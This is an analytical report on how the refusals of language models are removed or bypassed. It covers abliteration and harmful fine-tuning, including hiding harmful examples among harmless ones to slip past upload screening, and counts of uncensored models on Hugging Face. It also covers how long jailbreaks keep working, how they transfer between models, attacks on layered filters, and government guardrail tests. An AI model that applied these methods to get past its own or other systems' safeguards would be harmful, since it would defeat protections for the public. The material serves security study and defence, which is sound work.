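A jailbreak prompt has to work every time someone uses it, whereas one person can alter a model once and let everyone else download the result. Suppose 1,000 people each have 20 requests that a model refuses, and a public jailbreak works on 40% of tries. They would need about 1,000 × 20 / 0.4 = 50,000 tries, and 30,000 would fail. If one of them removes the model's refusals and posts the file, the other 999 can download it and ask their questions in plain words.

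The altered file also keeps working after developers have trained their hosted models to resist a popular prompt. Sokhansanj (2025) draws the same contrast in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* and adds that jailbreaks take expertise to write, though people with no computing training have written working ones. Someone who downloads an altered model doesn't need to know anything about attacks.

Prompts are still useful because they work on hosted models and don't require a powerful computer. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at the usual precision of two bytes per weight. Rounding each weight to half a byte, a form of compression called quantization, reduces this to 4 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion weights, would still need about 336 gigabytes after the same compression.

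### Retraining a model to stop refusing

People can alter a model by abliteration, the edit that stops its weights from producing the refusal direction, or by retraining, which uses the same procedure as the developer's safety training but with the opposite examples. For instance, someone could train the publisher's model that never names the murderer on 100 questions about detective novels, each followed by the murderer's name. The model would probably then name murderers in other novels too, because it already contains information about the plots and the retraining only has to stop it from refusing.

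The training examples don't have to be harmful. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish training on harmful answers from training on ordinary conversations with the refusals deleted. A pretrained model that learns to chat from these filtered conversations never learns to refuse.

Retraining is also cheap, partly because a common method called LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. For a table of weights with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, which holds a million numbers, LoRA might add the product of two thin tables, 1,000 × 4 and 4 × 1,000, so training sets only 8,000 numbers. Sokhansanj cites a team that used LoRA in 2024 to remove most of the safeguards from a model with 70 billion weights for less than $200.

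### The test of 21 models

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, is the broadest test of retraining. The researchers attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways. Eight attacks retrained the model, two of them on harmless data, and the ninth changed the model's activations while it ran. For each combination of model and attack, a program tried 40 sets of training settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers. The researchers scored harm from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was.

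An altered model that complies with every request is not much use to a criminal if it has lost much of its ability. The researchers therefore considered only altered versions whose score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, had fallen by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, the version of Qwen3-8B rated most harmful was one whose score had fallen from 59% to 18%.

Even with the limit, at least one attack raised the harm score above 0.74 on every model, including five with added defences. For the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the highest scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. The most effective attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, which adds a jailbreak to the harmful examples used in training. Its average score across the models was 0.84, slightly above the 0.82 for retraining on harmful examples alone. Retraining on harmless data also increased harmful answers,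 so a business that adapts a model for its own work can accidentally weaken its refusals.

The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes the 21 models as leading, but none had more than 8 billion weights. Some also had weak guardrails before any attack, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct, which already scored 0.64. The researchers ran a few attacks on two larger models, with no sign that the extra size made them more resistant. After LoRA retraining on 64 harmful examples, Llama 3 70B scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version.

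### Retraining hosted models

Customers can retrain some hosted models too, by uploading examples to the developer's service. Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues tried this on GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro for *Illusory Safety*, a report FAR.AI published in February 2025. These were the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then let customers retrain. They also retrained an open-weight model with 70 billion weights, a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers.

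The researchers used jailbreak-tuning on four models, one each from DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They trained the DeepSeek model on 1,500 harmful and 1,500 harmless examples. OpenAI and Anthropic screened the data that customers uploaded, so for their models the researchers hid 100 harmful examples among 4,900 harmless ones. Google didn't block harmful data, and the researchers trained Gemini on 5,000 harmful examples. Before retraining, the models refused almost all harmful requests and the highest harm score was 6%, but afterwards all four scored above 80%. The researchers also tried about a dozen jailbreak prompts, most of which were much less effective than retraining.

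The report's full title names DeepSeek R1, but the researchers tested the full R1 only with jailbreak prompts and did not retrain it. They also found that a high score can be misleading, as one version of the smaller DeepSeek model scored 93% but had stopped reasoning and gave much worse answers. They read the answers from the version they reported and found that they were typically detailed.

Jailbreak-tuning may be less suitable for a model that strangers will download. FAR.AI's later paper, *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025), found that a GPT-4 model retrained this way was little more harmful than before when the researchers left the jailbreak out of their requests. Anyone who shared such a model would therefore have to share the jailbreak too.

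Nobody can share a retrained GPT-4o, because it stays on OpenAI's computers. Murphy and colleagues point out that a simple filter on the answers would have stopped their attacks on the three hosted models, and the companies could add one at any time.

### How many altered models are there?

Most altered models are on Hugging Face, a website where people publish models for others to download. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in the publication Transformer, reports that more than 6,500 models on the site had tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" in July 2026. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* found over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI security firm 10a Labs, gives the most detailed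 count and separates newly altered models from repackaged copies.

| Count | Period | What it covers | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | To July 2025 | Models that a program classified as lacking guardrails | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | To September 2025 | Model pages containing words such as "uncensored" | 8,608 |
| Garcia and colleagues | January 2024 to March 2026 | Newly altered models | 3,471 |
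| Garcia and colleagues | January 2024 to March 2026 | Compressed copies of altered models | 8,164 |
| NPR | May 2026 | Abliterated models | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models tagged as having no guardrails | More than 6,500 |

These numbers don't form a trend because each count uses a different definition. Lin and colleagues included pretrained models that never had guardrails, and one of these, Mistral-7B-v0.1, tops their list with about 20 million downloads. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", which could bring in models made for writing fiction. Garcia and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the pages and did not check its accuracy against human judgement.

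The totals also include compressed copies of the same models. Garcia and colleagues found an average of 2.4 compressed copies for each altered model. At that ratio, only about 1,900 of the 6,500 models in July 2026 would be distinct (6,500 / 3.4).

Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads of altered models, only slightly more than the 38.4 million for a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The altered models made up about 0.4% of everything on Hugging Face. The number of users is unknown because someone who runs a model on a new machine may download it again.

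At least 1,055 accounts had published an altered model of their own by March 2026, and 61% of them had published only one. But just three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, and one of them takes requests from the public. Most people who alter models leave the compression to others, so they don't need to know how to make a model run on a laptop. Models with 3 to 8 billion weights, which suit home computers, account for 41% of the total.

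### How well do altered models work?

Sokhansanj sent 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones, and used GPT-5 to judge the responses. The altered models complied at least partly with 80.0% of the requests, and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. He checked 300 of GPT-5's judgements himself and almost always agreed with it about whether the model had complied. Some altered models with 14 billion weights complied as often as others with 70 billion. The gap between altered and unaltered models isn't an exact measure of what the alterations did, because the altered models came from many families and he compared them with only five unaltered ones.

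Lin and colleagues got a similar result with 55 harmful requests. Models they had classified as lacking guardrails answered 69.3% of the requests without a stock refusal phrase, compared with 23.1% for models with guardrails. Checking for refusal phrases is a crude test, but GPT-4o also rated the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and they averaged 4.2 for models without guardrails and 1.9 for models with them.

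An "uncensored" label therefore doesn't guarantee an answer, and a small altered model may comply but give wrong instructions because it lacks the knowledge. Larger models are more of a concern. Stokel-Walker cites tests by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in August 2026, wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request after its safeguards were removed.

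### Automatic removal and paid access

Until late 2025, abliterating a model took some knowledge of its internal workings. In November 2025, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released a free program that automates the whole process. According to NPR, the user types two lines of instructions and may wait only a few minutes.

Garcia and colleagues found that people published about 89 newly altered models a month in the 22 months before this release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The program accounted for 54% of new altered models in early 2026. People apparently made the other 155 or so a month by other means, and that is still well above the earlier total, so the program explains only part of the increase. Its share may be higher than 54%, since many makers don't state their method. Applications built on altered models had already begun to increase in number in mid-2025,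 which Garcia and colleagues link to easier ways of downloading and running the models.

In May 2026, the security company Alice and the *Financial Times* used the program on Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3. Curry (2026) reports in *Researchers Strip AI Guardrails From Google, Meta Models in Minutes* that the altered models responded to requests about making a biological weapon, writing malware to steal card details and producing stories about child sexual abuse. Curry gives no success rate and doesn't say whether anyone checked that the instructions would work.

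Alice also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells safety testing to AI developers. Its chief executive, Noam Schwartz, told NPR that anyone with a $400 laptop can now run the program. That is plausible for small models, but Llama 3.3 has 70 billion weights and would need about 35 gigabytes of memory even after heavy compression, which is probably more than a $400 laptop has.

People without the hardware to run an altered model can pay for access to one. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) describes a Palo Alto start-up that, within weeks of GLM-5.3's release, began selling access to a version without many of the usual safeguards. Garcia and colleagues describe another company that paid a well-known maker of altered models to alter a Mistral model. Other people then published 73 repackaged copies of the altered model.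 Such services seem fairly new, since Sokhansanj found only one altered model among the 529 models on OpenRouter in October 2025.

A paid service lets anyone with a credit card use the largest altered models. It also puts a company between the user and the model again. That company could keep records and ban customers, but it has little commercial reason to do so when it advertises a model that never refuses.

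### The risk to downloaders

People who download an altered model have to trust whoever made it, because they can't read billions of weights the way they can read a prompt. In November 2026, security researchers at Malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model pages on Hugging Face and found five "uncensored" models that contained attacks on their users. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that two contained a program for taking control of Windows computers. The other three contained hidden instructions for AI coding assistants to download and run a script.

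People had downloaded the five models 2,428 times. Hugging Face had disabled them all by 29 November, but the downloaded copies are still on people's computers, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). One of the files was also still available from another site.

### Where Hugging Face draws the line

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker notes that a model without safeguards wasn't necessarily designed for any of these things, but Lin and colleagues treat uploading such models as a breach of the policy. They report that the company steps in only when users complain, and that just 16.5% of the models they counted carried its warning about unsuitable content.

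In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for offensive cyber operations. The same maker's other altered models stayed up, including another GLM-5.3 that supposedly refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. A different maker's version, described as built for offensive cybersecurity and tested on writing ransomware, also stayed up. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one and left the others.

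A rule based on what a model was designed for depends heavily on the maker's description, which the maker can rewrite without changing the weights. A ban on all altered models would be clearer, but it would also cover those used for research or fiction, and makers could still upload altered models under harmless-sounding names.

Removing a model may not achieve much once others have copied it. The models averaged 2.4 copies each, but one popular maker's 192 models led to about 1,800 copies, more than nine each, while the rest averaged about two. Garcia and colleagues argue that acting against the few accounts that do most of the copying would have more effect than acting against the makers, but those accounts also repackage harmless models.

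### Censorship or protection?

Weidmann calls refusals censorship. He told NPR that an AI model is a tool for finding and processing information, much like a search engine, and that criminals will use it as they use other tools. He mainly objects to a handful of companies deciding what everybody else may ask. He argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power forever. He has a point about unequal access, because a developer can always run its own model without refusal training. His argument is more persuasive for political or sexual subjects than for nerve agents, but abliteration removes refusals on all of them.

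Altered models also have legitimate uses. Schwartz mentions security research and catching criminals, and Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US counterterrorism research centre, says police could use them to simulate terrorist attacks. Weidmann says most of the demand comes from legitimate research, but nobody can easily check this because the models run on private computers.

Hunter worries less about the information altered models provide than about the encouragement they give. He has seen them respond to a plan to build a bomb with bubbly enthusiasm, and fears the effect on someone who has nobody else to talk to. A search engine doesn't encourage its users like this, which weakens Weidmann's comparison.

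Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but thinks offering ready-made models to everyone is a different matter. He wants Hugging Face to discuss it. The added danger depends on how many would-be criminals lack the skill or patience to run a removal program, and that number shrinks as the programs become easier to use.

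Catherine Flick, a professor who studies ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits of altered models don't justify the risks, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of Stokel-Walker's article. Andrew Arditi, whose research on the refusal direction made abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". He would like researchers to look for a way to let people customise a model's limits without removing nearly all of them.

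## How long, and on how many models, does a published jailbreak work?

An altered model works as long as somebody has the file, but a jailbreak prompt can stop working when the developer changes the model or the service around it. Hadley (2026) points out in *Guardrails Under Test* that the developer of a hosted model can update, restrict or withdraw it. Any change reaches every user at once. Such changes made public jailbreaks for GPT-3.5 much less effective in 2023.

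The developer of an open-weight model can fix a weakness only in the next release, so copies of the old one stay vulnerable. Even if 90% of users switch to a new version that resists a certain jailbreak, the people who want to use that jailbreak will keep the old version. The old model becomes less attractive with time, though, because a jailbreak for a 2023 model only gets answers as good as a 2023 model can write.

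### A jailbreak that worked on two DeepSeek models

A new release may not fix the weakness at all. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) describes FAR.AI's attempts to jailbreak DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The model refused all of the researchers' requests about cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons when asked directly, but each of three attacks got harmful answers to 98–100% of the requests in every subject area.

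| Attack | Overall success rate | Attacker's time | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak that imitates a test mode without restrictions | 100% | About 15 minutes | The user's prompt |
| False claim to be a user with special authority | 99.6% | About 45 minutes | The user's prompt and the system prompt |
| Prefilled text suggesting the request has passed a safety check | 99.6% | About 150 minutes | The user's prompt, the system prompt and the start of the answer |

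The first jailbreak was originally posted on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2, V4-Pro's predecessor, and it worked on V4-Pro without any changes. The same text worked for many requests, so a person with no particular skill could reuse it. V4-Pro kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and programming when jailbroken.

Struppek and colleagues present the result as a danger of open-weight releases, because nobody can patch downloaded copies. But they ran all three attacks through DeepSeek's own hosted service, where the company could have filtered out a prompt that was already public or stopped accepting prefilled answers. DeepSeek failed both to train the new model to resist a known jailbreak and to block it on the service. It can still fix the service, but the downloaded copies will keep the weakness.

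Known techniques have also worked on other hosted models. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI built a program that recombines parts of existing jailbreaks, and used it to attack four hosted models. FAR.AI then estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, defined as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every area tested. Some of the successful jailbreaks used parts from public forums and code repositories, which FAR.AI says anyone could find in about 15 minutes. The program found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. All four developers could change their services at any time, so the difference must come from how much they had already done to prevent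 jailbreaks.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

The most drastic remedy for a jailbreak is to withdraw the model. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use, with strong safeguards. It also released Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected organisations that defend software. Three days later, the US Department of Commerce barred the company from giving foreign nationals access to either model. Fortune (2026) reported that the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everybody.

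The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers about a jailbreak. The risk-analysis company RANE (2026) writes that the jailbreak reportedly gave access to Mythos 5 in a way that threatened national security, and that the White House worried China might gain access. Anthropic described it at the time as a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", as quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*.

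Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's fuller account. The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers little they could not already get elsewhere. But Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result, and the administration gave a different account. According to Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, White House adviser David Sacks blamed Anthropic for declining to fix the problem on the government's terms.

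Anthropic then trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, the day after the government lifted its order. The new filter also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and it passes every request it stops to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. The 99% figure applies only to the technique Amazon reported, so someone who varies that technique may get past the filter more often, just as rewording made old jailbreaks work again on GPT-3.5.

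Fable 5 was withdrawn for nearly three weeks, which stopped defenders as well as attackers from using it. Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* reports that dozens of security experts and executives signed an open letter against the order, arguing that it would slow the people who find and fix flaws before criminals can exploit them. Meanwhile, on 13 June, Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2. Sivesind contrasts it with Mythos because neither Z.ai nor a government can switch off the downloaded copies.

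The dispute also showed that there is no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A jailbreak's score would depend on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs and how easily people can find it. Posting a jailbreak publicly would therefore raise its score even if nothing else changed. The DeepSeek jailbreak would probably score high on ease of use and ease of discovery, since users only had to copy a prompt.

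### A fix for GPT-5.5 that outsiders could not verify

Outside testers don't always get to check whether a fix works. AISI found a universal jailbreak for the safeguards meant to stop GPT-5.5 from helping with cyberattacks, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). Experts needed six hours to develop the jailbreak, which worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied for the test, including in long tasks where the model takes many steps by itself.

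OpenAI made several changes to its safeguards in response. AISI could not verify the final version because the one OpenAI gave it had a configuration problem. OpenAI reports that its final version blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from other outside tests, but it is unclear from OpenAI's account whether AISI's jailbreak would still have worked when the model was released.

Even if the jailbreak did work, a user might not have been able to rely on it for long. OpenAI runs a fast program that picks out conversations about cybersecurity. A second model then checks them and blocks dangerous answers. Accounts that set off enough warnings may face a review by staff, tighter limits or a ban.

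### From open-weight models to hosted ones

The DeepSeek jailbreak worked on a model it wasn't developed for, which researchers call transfer. Transfer between versions of an open-weight model saves an attacker some work. Transfer from an open-weight model to a hosted one could matter much more, because an attacker could develop a jailbreak in private, with gradients and unlimited tries, and send the hosted service only the finished prompt.

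In 2023, Zou and colleagues used gradient search to find text that jailbroke small open-weight models, including two versions of Vicuna. When they added the same text to requests for hosted models, they reported success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM 2, but only 2.1% on Claude.

The results did not hold up as a general rule. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) ran the search three times on each of three sets of source models and tried the resulting text on 13 open-weight models. They measured how many more harmful answers each model gave with the added text than without it. The average increase was zero for Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling 7B. Text found on either the 7-billion-weight or the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 did not work reliably even on the other version. They reproduced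 the 2023 result for GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

How a model was trained made a large difference. The most resistant models had learned from rewards or from comparisons of better and worse answers. Models that had only learned to imitate example answers, such as Vicuna, often refused harmful requests when asked directly, but the added text easily overcame those refusals. Meade and colleagues found that gradient search does not reliably produce text that transfers to the resistant models, though they do not rule out that such text exists.

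Transfer is hard to measure on hosted models, because their developers may have added a filter or trained the model on the attack being tested. Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing, so a low success rate on GPT-4 a year later could mean either that the text never transferred well to that model or that OpenAI had defended against it.

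GPT-3.5 has stayed an easy target for this kind of attack. *TAO-Attack* (2026) describes an improved gradient search. The text it found using Vicuna 7B succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models were higher than those of older methods but still low.

### Prompts that transfer better

Jailbreaks found by gradient search may transfer unusually poorly to other models. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares seven methods by taking prompts that had worked on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and sending them to two hosted reasoning models. The table shows five of the methods.

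| Method used on Qwen3-8B | Success on OpenAI's o4-mini | Success on Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GCG (gradient search) | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| PAIR (rewriting by a language model) | 18.7% | 27.3% |
| H-CoT (designed for reasoning models) | 43.3% | 44.7% |
| AutoRAN (designed for reasoning models) | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| The researchers' own method | 64.0% | 71.3% |

The researchers had an interest in their own method doing well, but even the older alternatives far outperformed gradient search. This makes sense if the gibberish that gradient search produces depends on the peculiarities of one model's weights, while a persuasive story or a confusing chain of reasoning exploits something many models share.

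*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports that multi-turn attacks developed on a single open-weight model also had high success rates on leading hosted models without adaptation. Among open-weight models, attacks developed on stronger models often worked on smaller ones, but the largest model was much less vulnerable to attacks developed on other models. An attacker would therefore do better to develop attacks on a large model, and the available open-weight models keep improving.

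Image attacks have fared worse. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes images made to jailbreak a small Qwen model that can read pictures. With the paper's best method, GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 26% of requests, compared with 24% without any attack. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 30% without the attack to 20% with it. The researchers attribute the weak results to the difference in size between the models, but they lacked the resources to test images made on a larger model.

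Results also vary among models from the same company. In *JailBound* (2026), prompts developed on the 14-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 succeeded 56.5% of the time on the 32-billion-weight version, but only 35.5% on the smallest version. They succeeded 50.2% of the time on a one-billion-weight Llama model, which is from a different company. Hosted models from Anthropic and OpenAI had the lowest rates, and Gemini models came in between.

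### Why similar models share jailbreaks

The punctuation-counting toy model from the first section shows how a jailbreak can work on one model and fail on another with the same design. Its weights were a = 2 for question marks and b = −3 for exclamation marks, so adding one exclamation mark to a question brought the score below zero, and the model answered. In a second model, with a = 1 and b = −2, the same change lowers the score from 1 to −1, so the jailbreak works there too. In a third, with a = 2 and b = 1, it raises the score from 2 to 3, and the model still refuses.

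The weights of two real language models are hard to compare directly, because different models can store the same information in different places. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, instead compared which prompts each model treats as alike. They ran 10,000 harmless prompts through each model, recorded its activations at a late layer, and found the 100 prompts whose activations were closest to those of each prompt. The similarity of two models is then

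similarity = neighbours that both models agree on / all neighbours that either model finds.

Suppose we look for only the two nearest neighbours of a request for a bread recipe. In one model, they are requests for cake and soup recipes. In another, they are the request for a cake recipe and a question about bakeries. Of these three different neighbours, the models have one in common, so their similarity for this prompt is 1/3. For real models, the researchers rarely saw an overall similarity above 0.5.

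They then tested 33 jailbreak strategies on 313 harmful requests, using 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each model answered every prompt ten times, and a language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how useful it would be for causing harm. A jailbreak's strength was the average of the ten scores, and its success was the highest of the ten scores.

The stronger a jailbreak was on one model, the more likely it was to succeed on another, and strength predicted success most reliably when the two models were similar. Among the 380 pairings, strength was never a weak predictor when the models were highly similar. When they were dissimilar, how well it predicted success varied a lot. Its reliability tracked similarity more closely among models with at least 14 billion weights.

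In this study, a strong jailbreak is one that works consistently, and the strategies were not tuned to a single model. Tuning a prompt heavily on one model may instead make it less likely to work on others. *JailBound* compares two sets of prompts from the same search and finds that the more aggressively optimised set transferred less well. On the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5, for example, that set succeeded 31.5% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the other set.

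### Training one model on another's answers

Similar models often have similar training, so the correlation alone can't show that similar activations cause jailbreaks to transfer. Angell and colleagues therefore tried to make models more similar through distillation, which means training a student model to imitate a teacher model's answers. They used three pairs of open-weight models from different families, such as Gemma 2 27B as the teacher and Qwen2.5 14B as the student.

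The researchers gave the teacher 52,000 instructions, all harmless, and trained the student on its answers. They also included 5,120 of the student's own refusals in the training data so that it would not lose its ability to refuse.

To give the teacher's answers, a student has to make many of the same distinctions between prompts, so its activations come to group them in a similar way. In the toy, this would be like moving the student's a and b closer to the teacher's, so that a change in punctuation that works on one is more likely to work on the other. The similarity between the Gemma and Qwen models rose from 0.28 to 0.42, mostly early in the training. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the student succeeded more often on the teacher after the training than before. This held for both the fixed set of jailbreaks and new ones that the researchers found with gradient search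 on the student.

The experiment supports an explanation that Zou and colleagues offered in 2023: text found on Vicuna may have worked so well on OpenAI's models because Vicuna had learned partly from ChatGPT's answers. The experiment may also mean that an attacker could prepare to attack a hosted model by collecting its answers to thousands of innocent questions, which would be hard to tell apart from normal use. But all the teachers in the experiment were open-weight models without filters, so it did not show that the method works against a hosted service.

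Distillation, in which a smaller Llama model was trained on a larger one's answers, hardly changed how similar the two were, perhaps because they already had so much in common. Angell and colleagues conclude that training a model to refuse more firmly can't solve the problem, and recommend separate filters that developers can inspect and update.

### Attacking several safeguards at once

A service may filter requests, use a model that refuses harmful ones, and filter answers, and a jailbreak has to get past all three layers. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) built such a system around Qwen3-14B to test how well the layers work together. Their best filters used a Gemma 2 model with a few examples of what to block. An existing attack that rewrites requests to be more persuasive never succeeded against this system on a set of clearly harmful requests, even with 40 tries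 at each.

The researchers' own attack targets the layers one at a time and combines the results in a single prompt. It succeeded on 71% of the same requests, counting only answers with the highest score for harmfulness. The researchers had set the filters to reject 15% of harmless requests, which is more than most services could accept. The attack needed only black-box access, but the attacker had to be able to tell which layer had blocked each attempt.

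They then tested whether the attack would transfer from one system to another. They built a simpler system with filters based on a different model, developed the parts of the attack that get past the filters there, and used them on the original system. This succeeded on 33% of the requests and needed only 40 queries to the target for each request, so a developer would be less likely to notice it. An outsider would probably succeed less often, because the researchers had picked the most promising candidates by trying them on the target's individual filters, which an outsider usually can't do. The researchers expect this version to fail against a filter that checks an answer while the model is writing it.

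McKenzie and colleagues report that attacking layers separately also revealed vulnerabilities in the hosted services for Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. Claude's service showed users which layer had blocked a request, and GPT-5's users could work it out. The researchers advise developers to make refusals from every layer look the same. To make attacks harder to transfer, they suggest training filters on private data and not publishing those filters or closely related ones, since attackers can practise on a published filter.

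## How much do guardrails differ between models, and why?

Some models refuse far more reliably than others, so a jailbreak may work almost every time on one model and almost never on another. The difference is hard to measure because studies use different harmful requests, attacks and judges, and some run models with filters that others leave out. A model with a 40% jailbreak success rate in one study isn't necessarily safer than a model with a 60% rate in another, so the useful comparisons are between models tested in the same way.

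### From DeepSeek to GLM-5.2

In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested three DeepSeek models alongside four US models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4). It sent them overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

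One of the four American models, gpt-oss, is also open-weight, so the comparison was not strictly between open-weight and hosted models. CAISI also has a national interest in the outcome. Its duties include assessing foreign AI, and NIST's announcement quotes US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates". This interest could affect which results the agency emphasises, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of 86 percentage points.

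GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, was harder to jailbreak. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) used 30 requests for help with hacking, on subjects such as sabotage and evading security software, that each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. Testers sent each model the requests plainly, then again with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. Language models judged whether each answer fully complied, and a separate score measured how many relevant details it contained.

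GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, even with the most effective jailbreak. That jailbreak also tended to make its answers less detailed.

Picking the best of 30 jailbreaks can make a model's guardrails look weaker than they are if testers choose and score the jailbreak on the same requests. If each jailbreak really works on 10% of requests, some will do better by luck on a set of only 30, and the best will succeed on about 22% on average. Any such bias would have raised the jailbreak success rate measured for GLM-5.2, which makes its low rate more convincing. But 30 requests are too few to measure a low rate precisely. A jailbreak that failed on all 30 could still work on almost 10% of similar requests.

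By contrast, GLM-5.2 never refused on ten tasks from ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill developed at Carnegie Mellon University. In each task, a model receives a flawed version of the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, along with the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build an attack that exploits the flaw. It works alone for up to 300 messages. CAISI concludes that GLM-5.2's safeguards don't fully prevent it from helping with attacks when nobody states an overtly malicious purpose.

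The testers also asked sensitive questions about biology. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of them than the other Chinese models but many more than the American ones.

The American models in these guardrail tests had their developers' filters switched on, as they do for the public. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 and ran them without adding filters. It did not test Z.ai's own service, where the results might differ. The comparison is realistic for a criminal choosing between a hosted model and a download, but it can't show which company trained its model better. The comparison among the Chinese models is fairer because they all ran without filters, and GLM-5.2 appeared more resistant to jailbreaks than the others.

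GLM-5.2 also did well against prompt injection. None of 31 public attacks hijacked it through text planted in emails, calendar events or documents. When a program tailored attacks to each model, hijacking GLM-5.2 took more attempts than hijacking other open-weight models, but fewer than hijacking the American hosted models.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

In July 2026, CAISI and the UK's AISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before the planned release of its weights. The model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write attacks or break into a simulated company network, according to the institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It completed all 32 steps of the network attack in one of ten attempts.

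Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. These figures compare hacking skill, not guardrails, because the testers had switched off the American models' filters to measure their full ability. The set-up can also affect a score. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in this assessment and 21.4% in CAISI's own report from the same month.

Simple techniques bypassed the safeguards of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, between 64% and 100% of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The same attacks failed against "safeguarded" Claude models, which suggests that Claude's filters were on.

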